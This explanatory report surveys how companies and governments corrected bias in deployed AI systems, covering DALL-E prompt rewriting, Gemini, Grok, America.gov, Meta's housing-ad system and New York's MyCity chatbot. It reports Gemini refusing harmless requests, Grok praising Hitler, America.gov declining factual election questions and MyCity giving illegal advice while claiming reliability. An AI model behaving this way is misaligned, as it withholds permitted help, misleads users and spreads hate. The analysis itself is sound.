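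The announcement didn't mention added words either. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how users found them by asking for signs with unfinished text. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". The program had apparently added the word to the end of the prompt, so the model drew it as the sign's text. A spokesperson then told the magazine that OpenAI did modify "underspecified" prompts, choosing race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

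Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a sticking plaster that made the system only seem less biased. That is a fair description of the model, but the change did affect the pictures, which are what matter to somebody who needs a picture of a doctor. Its practical weakness is that the program edits the user's prompt regardless of what the user has in mind.

For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI used a language model to rewrite prompts, since it can take the rest of the sentence into account. Inside ChatGPT, GPT-4 expanded a short request into a detailed description and sent that to the image generator. People in images from an early trial tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions to ask for more varied people. It also tried adding a second rewriting step. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) scores combinations of these changes on how closely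 they produced the behaviour the company wanted, though the scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

| | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No second rewrite | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| Second rewrite by GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instructions alone added 3.2 points, while a second rewrite added more than 10, even with the old instructions. OpenAI still launched with the tuned instructions and without the second rewrite, because it would have made the system slower and more complicated.

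The rewriting had side effects, especially in early versions. It changed details that users had asked for, put people into scenes that had none, and gave human attributes to things that weren't human. Words added to describe one person could also change how another person looked. In one test scene with a violinist and a guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but describing the guitarist as African didn't have this effect. OpenAI conceded that its default mix of people might not match the population of any particular region.

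Part of the tilt came from the training data, which rewriting prompts couldn't change. OpenAI filters sexual images out of that data, and the filter had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones, which it says reduced the model's bias against drawing women. This fix affects every picture, however the request is worded. It may also have overcorrected, since the people in the new model's pictures tended to be women, though the system card doesn't connect the two.

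### Gemini's historical scenes

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people with an image model called Imagen 2. Users soon found that Gemini drew people of colour as German soldiers of 1943 and as founding fathers of the United States. Google stopped the feature on 22 February, as Morris reported that day in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

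Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He writes that Google wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone in the pictures to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning that produced a range of ethnicities "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

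The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" names no ethnicity, so a rule that looks for missing descriptions would treat it like "a firefighter". The date and country imply most of the missing description, but a system can use them only if it applies its knowledge of history before diversifying the image. Four months earlier, OpenAI's system card had warned that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning.

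The second fault Raghavan described was that the model became far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He doesn't explain why the model changed. This caution made the first fault worse, because users normally get around an unwanted default by being more specific. A user who dislikes the mix can ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a request that Gemini should simply carry out. If the system refuses requests like that, the user can't correct the picture.

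Raghavan writes only of "tuning", which could mean further training, hidden instructions or both. Many people retelling the story nevertheless state as fact that Google was adding words to prompts, as OpenAI had done. Google could fix a faulty instruction by simply deleting it, but it could not do the same with a preference in the model's weights.

The bias correction also caused hallucinations, including the historically inaccurate soldiers in pictures of the Wehrmacht. Raghavan correctly notes in his post that hallucinations are a known challenge for all language models, but this is a poor excuse for an error that resulted from a deliberate design choice.

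Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. This prevented more inaccurate pictures of soldiers, but it also blocked harmless ones, such as football teams and birthday cards with people on them. Google couldn't realistically roll the feature back, because it was three weeks old and had no earlier good version. The pause lasted about six months. In late August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users and in English. It cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The app still wouldn't produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. Google didn't publish figures comparing historical accuracy before and after the change, so the main evidence that the new version was better is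 that no comparable scandal followed.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It replies publicly when users tag it under a post on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor the replies around the clock.

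Musk himself complained that Grok leaned the other way. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump brutally fact checked by Truth Social's new AI tool*, he announced several changes to Grok after it gave answers he disagreed with, such as one that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. When Grok answered that right-wing violence had become more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, Musk wrote that it was "parroting legacy media".

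On 6 July 2025 xAI added lines to the public prompt instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X, adopted the name "MechaHitler", and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts, removed the line about politically incorrect claims and stopped Grok's text replies.

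In a statement on 12 July, xAI gave a different cause. It said that an update to the software that feeds the bot had mistakenly added old instructions to the prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, without changing the language model itself. The instructions stayed there for 16 hours, until the company disabled the replies the following afternoon.

To find the responsible lines, xAI ran what engineers call ablations. They remove part of the instructions, feed the model the same posts again and see whether the bad replies stop. The company named three lines as the main culprits:

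- one saying that Grok tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- one telling it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- one telling it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

Only the first line sounds dangerous, and a reviewer who read them one by one could easily have approved the other two. The second resembles the line about matching the user's "vibe" in ChatGPT's old prompt. It would do little harm in a reply to a post about football, but in a reply to an antisemitic post it tells the model to match that tone, and the first line removes a reason to hold back. xAI said that the lines led Grok to prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly.

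xAI deleted the whole restored set, reran copies of the threads that had set off the worst replies, and reorganised the code. It published no rates, such as how often each version of the prompt produced an antisemitic reply, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

How much of the incident the mistake explains is disputed. The timing of the worst replies fits xAI's account. But TechCrunch reported on 6 July, a day before the faulty update, that Grok was already writing about the influence of "Jewish executives" in Hollywood. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to versions of Grok from different months and found that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right. A 16-hour accident doesn't explain that steady shift, which was in a direction Musk had asked for.

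The two accounts are compatible. The old lines may well have returned by accident, but somebody at xAI had once written them on purpose, and the company was deliberately changing the public prompt in the same direction that week. The accident would explain why the replies got so much worse overnight, but not why Grok was moving in that direction at all. xAI also removed the public line about politically incorrect claims but did not list it among the instructions it blamed, and there is no test of that line by itself.

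Deleting the lines didn't fully solve the problem, because what they had produced was now on the web, where Grok's searches could find it. On 15 July xAI reported that its new model, Grok 4, had been searching the web when users asked for its surname, finding the viral posts about "MechaHitler", and giving that as its answer. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt again.

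### America.gov and questions about elections

On 29 September 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot run by the General Services Administration, which handles shared services for federal agencies. It uses Grok and Google's Gemini to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites, writes Stan (2026) in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*.

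On its first day, the site's chatbot repeatedly contradicted President Donald Trump. CNN's fact checker, Daniel Dale, listed examples, and Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reprints several of them. The chatbot gave the certified result of the 2020 election, in which Joe Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232. It also said that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025 and that official data didn't support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment.

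On Wednesday Dale wrote on X that the government seemed to have altered the chatbot, which "no longer debunks Trump lies". The site now replied that it couldn't answer the questions about the election or the one about whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. Dale found the same on "numerous other topics" and noted that the earlier answers had been accurate and based on official federal information.

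Other reporters saw the change earlier, and some saw only a partial change. Associated Press journalists noticed different answers while Trump was still speaking at the launch, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). The site declined to answer "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felony charges. Judd Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026) reports that the site answered a question about grocery prices clearly on Tuesday morning, refused in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by the evening. On Wednesday, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the site refused to discuss the 2020 election but still corrected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

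The evidence for a change is therefore strong on the election and Trump's legal record, where several reporters got refusals, and weaker on the economy. Dale and the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times carried, got opposite results about inflation on the same day. They worded the question differently, and they may have asked at different hours or reached different models. No reporter mentions asking each question several times, which would have helped explain the difference.

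The refusal AFP received, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", reads like the result of an instruction or a filter for certain topics. If the government had deleted the election documents from the knowledge base, the system would more likely have answered that it found no information. This is an inference, since no outsider has seen the system prompt, and AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings.

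The White House has not explained it either. An unnamed official told Dale on Tuesday that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide more features and the most accurate federal information. According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), the official added that the president and administration "have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election". The official was replying to questions about the corrections, before Dale reported that they had stopped, and neither confirmed nor denied a change.

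A site for passports and benefits may have good reasons to stay out of politics, but certified election results and impeachments are matters of record, and the site refused to answer questions about them that had correct answers. Whether the refusals also amount to bias depends on which questions the site refuses. If it answers whether Bill Clinton was impeached but not whether Trump was, the refusals are biased even though each one sounds neutral. A tester could check this in an afternoon by asking paired questions.

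### What publishing prompts and reviewing changes would prevent

People have called for openness since DALL·E 2. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that without transparency the public can't properly assess such models and can only speculate about how companies adjust them. The obvious remedies are to publish the system prompt, so that instructions aren't hidden, and to have a second person approve each change, to catch bad ones.

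xAI had promised both in May 2025, and the Hitler posts came less than two months later. Publication did help outsiders. They could read the line about politically incorrect claims and see when xAI added and removed it. But the lines that xAI blames weren't in the published file. Other software had added them to the prompt on its way to the model, so anyone checking GitHub on the morning of 8 July would have been reading the wrong text. A published prompt is good evidence only if it is the complete text the model receives.

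Even a complete published system prompt covers only part of a system. It wouldn't include a preference that Google had trained into Gemini's weights, or the rules of an output filter. It is also useful only to readers who can predict how an instruction will affect the model's output, and xAI itself had to run experiments to discover that an instruction to reflect a post's tone was part of the problem with Grok's replies.

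Review is better at catching accidental changes than at stopping deliberate ones. A simple automatic check could compare the full text sent to the model with the last approved version and stop the release if they differ. If xAI's account is right, this check would have caught the restored lines before anyone saw a reply. But it would have let through the line of 6 July, which xAI added deliberately. A reviewer who works for the person demanding a change is also in a weak position to refuse it. Reviewers of a government chatbot would face the same problem if the order came from the government's leaders.

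For America.gov, publishing changes to the prompt would have done more good than reviewing them. A public, dated record would show whether someone added an instruction about elections on 29 September, and at what hour. The administration has already accepted the principle of disclosure for its suppliers. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, which cites an AI model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Under the order, language models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and vendors can disclose their system prompts as one way to show compliance.

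Publishing a model's instructions mainly makes a failure easier to explain afterwards. Reviewing them beforehand prevents some failures if the review includes testing. The tests need a stated aim, such as the numerical targets for Meta's housing advertisements. Grok's instructions set no such target for "well substantiated" claims, so what qualifies depends entirely on the model.

### How well instructions reduce bias in controlled tests

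One way to test an instruction against bias is to change one detail about a person and see whether the answer changes. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks did this with job applications in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave language models CVs that differed in signs of the candidate's race or sex and asked whether to offer an interview. Earlier studies had suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove differences between groups.

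Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, and the instructions that had worked without them no longer reliably removed the gap. Every model that showed a gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all more than a year old, so the size of the gap may be different in current models.

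The result suggests that a short test may not be enough to approve a prompt. The same instruction had a different effect when the surrounding text changed, much as Grok's instructions about tone became dangerous in particular threads. A useful test would therefore use the operator's complete prompt and real conversations, including hostile ones.

Political slant is harder to measure because people disagree about where the middle is. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, raters found the answers less slanted.

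This is decent evidence that a plain instruction can reduce the slant people perceive, at least in short answers. But an answer can seem neutral without being accurate. A model can seem more neutral by hedging and giving both sides, which suits a question about tax rates or gun laws but would make an answer about who won the 2020 election worse. A chatbot that refused every political question might also look perfectly neutral on such a scale.

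## Meta's housing advertisements: correcting bias while the system runs

Meta and the US Department of Justice agreed on numerical standards for how neutral Meta had to be in showing housing advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The AI involved is a set of models that predict which users will respond to an advertisement, and the bias is in who sees it. From January 2023, Meta's software measured who had seen each housing advertisement while it was still running and changed who was likely to see it next.

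### How an advertisement open to everyone reaches mostly one group

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to every adult in a city. The budget covers only some of them, so Meta has to choose. Each time a user is about to see an advertisement, Meta holds an auction among all those aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

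total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. In an invented example, the landlord bids $10 per click and the quality score is 0.05. If the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, the total value is 0.35 for a man and 0.25 for a woman. If a rival advertisement has a total value of 0.28 for everyone, the landlord's advertisement wins every auction to reach a man and loses every auction to reach a woman. Real auctions have many rivals with different values, so the result is less extreme. But a small difference in predictions can still become a large difference in who sees the advertisement, even though the landlord never asked to reach men in particular.

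The skew can also reinforce itself. If mostly men see the advertisement, mostly men click on it, and the model learns little about which women would have been interested.

### The 2022 settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint about Facebook's housing advertisements in August 2018. The following year, Facebook settled a separate case with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. Facebook removed targeting options that described protected groups and modified a tool that finds users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that still found demographic bias in the modified tool, called Special Ad Audience. The limits on what advertisers could select also did not change the ad auction.

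On 21 June 2022 the U.S. Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, this was its first case challenging algorithmic bias under that law. The complaint alleged that Meta's ad delivery models relied partly on protected characteristics such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads.

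Meta also agreed to build a system that would make the people who see an advertisement more closely resemble the people who could see it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the deal would lapse if the two sides couldn't agree on targets for this system, and the government could then take Meta to court. They agreed in January 2023, and a joint letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets and extended the agreement to 27 June 2026.

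Meta named the result the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means the gap between an advertisement's possible and actual audiences, not the statistical measure.

### The control loop

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta built the system. It repeats the following steps for as long as an advertisement runs:

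1. Define the eligible audience. This is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.
2. Count the impressions. An impression is one showing to one user, so a person who sees the advertisement five times counts five times. Sex comes from users' profiles.
3. Estimate ethnicity for a whole batch of impressions at a time, and add random noise to the counts.
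4. Compute the gap between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the impressions.
5. Raise or lower the advertisement's bid in the next auctions, depending on the user.
6. Add the new impressions to the count and measure again.

To calculate the baseline in the first step, Meta weights each person by the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days, because heavy users have more chances to see this one too. If an audience is half women, but the women each see 300 advertisements a month and the men 200, the baseline is 60% women.

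Meta has no profile field for ethnicity, so it estimates it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines US census figures on surnames with the ethnic make-up of a person's postcode area. Somebody called Garcia is very likely Hispanic if they live in a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood, but the name is weaker evidence elsewhere. Meta counts a person in a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. The method misclassifies some people, and Imana and colleagues warn that ignoring these errors may make disparities look smaller than they are.

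The noise prevents anyone from working out a single user's ethnicity by comparing the counts before and after an impression. It matters less as an advertisement gets more impressions. If the noise is typically 5 impressions in a batch of 100, it is 5% of the count at first. After 100 batches, the errors partly cancel out and total about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.

The gap in the fourth step is half the sum of the differences for all groups:

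gap = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

This equals the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the shares to match.

For the fifth step, Meta trained two controllers by reinforcement learning, one for sex and one for ethnicity. Each receives a string of numbers summarising the user's activity and an indication of which groups have seen too little of the advertisement so far, but not the user's sex or ethnicity. In training, a controller was rewarded for raising bids when the extra impressions went to underserved groups, so in effect it had to learn which patterns of activity are more common in each group. If the controllers' outputs differ for a user, the bid doesn't go up.

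Meta adjusts a bid by multiplying the first part of the advertisement's total value by a fixed number. In the example of the flat, a multiplier of 1.2 raises the value for a woman from 0.25 to 0.29, which beats the rival's 0.28. A multiplier of 0.7 lowers the value for a man from 0.35 to 0.26, so the flat loses. Meta chose the upward multiplier to bring a housing advertisement to the top of the auction about 40% of the time.

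### A worked example

Suppose women make up 50% of an advertisement's eligible audience but receive 350, or 35%, of its first 1,000 impressions. The gap is ½ × (|0.50 − 0.35| + |0.50 − 0.65|) = 0.15, or 15%. VRS begins to favour users whose activity resembles that of women, and women receive 60% of the next impressions. Once their overall share exceeds 50%, VRS favours men to the same degree. The real system takes measurements more often than this table shows.

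| Impressions so far | Of these, to women | Women's share | Gap | Next adjustment favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 35.0% | 15.0% | women |
| 2,000 | 950 | 47.5% | 2.5% | women |
| 3,000 | 1,550 | 51.7% | 1.7% | men |
| 4,000 | 1,950 | 48.8% | 1.3% | women |

The share overshoots because the controller receives only the direction of the gap, so it corrects a 2.5% gap as strongly as a 15% gap. The swings get smaller as the total number of impressions grows, but an advertisement whose budget runs out after 1,000 impressions keeps its 15% gap. This may be why the agreed targets are higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group that starts at 300.

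### Targets and compliance reviews

The targets are the percentages of housing advertisements that must have a gap of at most 10% and of at most 5%. They rose in three stages during 2023. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department accepted it. The table compares the final targets with the results for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

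| | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, gap up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Ethnicity, gap up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Ethnicity, gap up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in that period, but the ethnicity targets were harder to meet. Among advertisements with at least 300 impressions, the share with an ethnicity gap of 10% or less rose from 75.6% in Guidehouse's first review to 81.3% in its third, barely above the final target that had just taken effect.

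The targets are fairly loose. If half the audience should be women, a gap of 10% still meets the target, even though men get one and a half times as many impressions as women. The targets also allow nearly one advertisement in five to have a larger gap for ethnicity.

In every row of the 2024 review, Guidehouse's figures match Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. Guidehouse also ran Meta's measurement process on artificial data and found that the sampling of users introduced no bias. It calculated that undersized samples and uncounted impressions could have inflated the results by less than the margin by which Meta had passed. However, Guidehouse placed no advertisements of its own and received no information about costs.

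Meta's evidence that VRS caused the improvement comes from a two-week A/B test. Timmaraju and colleagues report that the share of advertisements with a gap above 10% was 76% lower for sex and 54% lower for ethnicity than among advertisements without VRS. With a version that could only raise bids, the reductions were 54% and 30%. The full version had achieved reductions of 92% and 68% in simulations, so the simulations overestimated its effect in the live auction.

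### What an outside audit found about reach and cost

Imana and colleagues ran the first fully independent test. They had no access to Meta's data, so they bought 36 pairs of advertisements. The two in each pair were identical, except that one was labelled as housing, which turns VRS on. The advertisements were for other things, such as university courses, golf and a hair product, because Meta may reject a real housing advertisement without the label. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

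VRS did what the settlement required. In the 18 pairs that tested ethnicity, the gap was always above 10% without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gap for sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so there was little to correct. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline, and they used the average audience of the VRS advertisements themselves, which almost automatically makes VRS look more effective. But a separate check supports the estimate. About 43% of the people on the lists whom Meta could match to accounts were Black, close to the 42% average.

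VRS brought this improvement, but advertisements using it reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. That is close to the increase of about 11% expected when a fixed budget reaches a tenth fewer people. In four of six pairs for the hair product, which Meta's models had shown mostly to Black users, fewer people in both of the groups compared saw the advertisement with VRS. Lawyers call this levelling down, meaning that the gap closes because the favoured group loses and nobody gains. These campaigns were small and short, and VRS took a few hours to start working, so the cost for a landlord who advertises for a month could be quite different.

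Such losses don't breach the settlement, because the targets measure only shares of impressions. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the gap is zero. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators based on the audit, argues that a fair system should count people and not reduce anyone's access. It also criticises VRS for ignoring combinations of traits. For example, if half the impressions go to white women and half to Black men, sex and ethnicity both look balanced, although no Black woman has seen the advertisement.

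The targets would also let Meta exempt its biggest customers, because an advertisement with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues calculated the possible effect using about 33,000 political advertisements. If a platform left out the largest 19%, as the ethnicity target permits, 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this. Its results were better for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group, but this does not show what the results were for those with a million.

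### Meta's case and a cheaper alternative

Timmaraju and colleagues note that experts disagree about what fairness should mean in an advertising auction. They defend their baseline by arguing that it is set by the advertiser's targeting, not Meta's ranking models, and that existing policies already limit discriminatory targeting. Advertisements also stay reasonably relevant, because everyone who sees one belongs to the audience the advertiser chose. VRS does not give the controllers any individual's ethnicity.

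That last point weakens the strongest evidence against VRS. Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The higher cost of VRS therefore comes from how Meta built it, and a balanced audience can be reached for less. But splitting the budget requires sorting individual users by ethnicity before showing them a housing advertisement, and the Justice Department had treated intentional classification by protected traits as discrimination in itself in its complaint. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could sort users using the estimates it already makes for VRS, but Meta makes those estimates only for groups.

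The criticism of secrecy is harder to answer, because Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS changed their bids or what that cost them, and it doesn't publish the batch size or the amount of noise. An outsider who finds a gap can't tell whether it comes from biased delivery or from the noise.

### Whether the system still runs

The agreement's term and the court's oversight ended on 27 June 2026, unless the parties obtained an extension late in the term. The court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, has no entry after January 2023. The agreement doesn't require Meta to keep VRS after the term ends, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept it.

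Meta still has a legal reason to keep using VRS. The government's promise not to sue over related conduct lasted only as long as the agreement, while the Fair Housing Act remains in force. But if the agreement was not extended, Meta no longer has to meet numerical targets and have someone check the results. Job and credit advertisements suggest how much that matters, because Meta extended VRS to them voluntarily, without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43 to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit offer, the share was 55 to 60%, not far from the 60 to 65% without VRS. The difference is large, though they tested only one advertisement on three audiences.

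The same method could settle whether VRS is still on for housing. Repeating all 36 pairs at the same budgets would cost $1,440.

### Retraining the prediction model instead

Timmaraju and colleagues class VRS as post-processing because it leaves the model that predicts clicks alone and changes what happens to its output. Meta could instead have tried to fix the model itself, by removing bias from its training data or by making fairness part of its training objective. The researchers don't report a test comparing the two approaches.

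Retraining may not remove the skew, because the model's predictions may be accurate. If women click on the landlord's advertisement less often than men, there is no error to correct, and a better model will reproduce the skew more faithfully. Rival advertisers can also cause a skew. If they pay more to reach women, the landlord's advertisement will lose those auctions even when its predicted click rates for men and women are equal. VRS corrects the audience whatever the cause, and it keeps working when users or rivals change.

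However, VRS starts afresh with every advertisement and can correct bias only after it has counted some impressions. Retraining could reduce bias from the first impression, and could also help with traits that no one is counting. A correction in the auction also stops as soon as Meta switches it off, just as adding words to image prompts worked only while OpenAI kept doing it.

### What the EU AI Act requires after release

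The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires some of this upkeep for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to place targeted job advertisements, but not housing ones. The Act would therefore cover an area where VRS did poorly in the audit, but not the one where it did well.

The company that provides a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. If the company has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform the businesses that use it. Those businesses must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days.

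Under a separate rule in the Act, developers of systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become the input for later operation. For example, a model might show a job mostly to men and then learn from their clicks. To find and correct bias, providers may in exceptional cases process sensitive data such as ethnicity, which data protection law otherwise restricts. The Act sets no numerical limit comparable to VRS's 10%, so a provider must decide how large a gap is acceptable and defend that choice.

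Under the Act's original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses on the Act's list, such as job advertisements, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The later dates apply only if the amendment became law before the original dates arrived.

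## New York City's business chatbot: keeping reference documents correct

From October 2023 to February 2026, New York City ran a chatbot that answered business owners' questions from the city's web pages. It gave illegal advice even though it had these official pages to draw on. The city changed the chatbot's model and prompt, strengthened the warnings around it and apparently restricted what it would answer. A new mayor eventually shut it down.

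### Launch and the first wrong answers

Mayor Eric Adams launched a test version of the MyCity chatbot on 16 October 2023. The New York City Mayor's Office (2023) promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. Adams presented limiting the bot to city pages as a protection against misinformation. According to Our Time Press, he said the city would not let people go "outside the span of what we know is accurate information".

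In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY published an investigation of the bot's answers. The Markup's follow-up, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), repeats some of the worst answers. The bot had answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for vouchers.

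Other reporters soon found more errors. Allen, in the Reuters article *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, reports that the bot gave the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour, although it had risen to $16 at the start of 2024. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reports that the bot suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The bot also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as it told customers.

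### The city's repairs

Adams admitted on 2 April that the bot was wrong in some areas but kept it online, arguing that new technology needs real use to fix its problems. By then the city had already strengthened the disclaimer, which had originally warned of occasional incorrect, harmful or biased content. The new version described the bot as a beta product and told visitors to check its answers against the links provided and not to use those answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes. The warning was on the web page around the chat and evidently had no effect on the model.

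A disclaimer also leaves users to find the errors themselves. Andrew Rigie, who represents restaurant owners, told Reuters that if he has to ask his lawyers whether an answer is correct, "it defeats the purpose".

The City of New York's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists the technical repairs. In April 2024 the city adjusted the bot's prompts and configuration several times. It moved the bot to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in May and to GPT-4o in June. In August it added question classification and a metrics dashboard, and in September it patched the translations. None of the listed repairs involved correcting, dating or removing reference pages. City staff may have done such work anyway, since editing a web page would hardly count as a chatbot release.

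Nobody published figures on how much these repairs helped. At a hearing recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024), Alex Foard of the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the agency in charge of the bot, credited model upgrades and other enhancements with reducing errors. He had no numbers with him and could not say whether the bot had access to current changes in city policy. At another hearing, the head of the agency, Matthew Fraser, said it had done substantial in-house testing before launch and had also held sessions where members of the public tried the bot and commented on its look and feel, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). The public sessions could not have caught the answer about tips. By September 2024, more than 19,000 people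 had asked the bot questions, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

### The audit and the shutdown

In March 2025 the city extended the bot to cover material from 311, its general information service. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the bot failed to answer some questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance in July and August 2025. It apologised that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, even though the questions were about those topics. The office itself had analysed 48 questions that the bot should have answered, and 23 of those about government services got no answer, including one about the current mayor.

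These refusals look like a side effect of the earlier repairs. The Markup later judged that the city had improved some answers but also appeared to have limited the kinds of questions the bot would take. Answering fewer questions reduces the bot's mistakes, but it also makes the bot less useful to people with routine questions, such as when to put the rubbish out.

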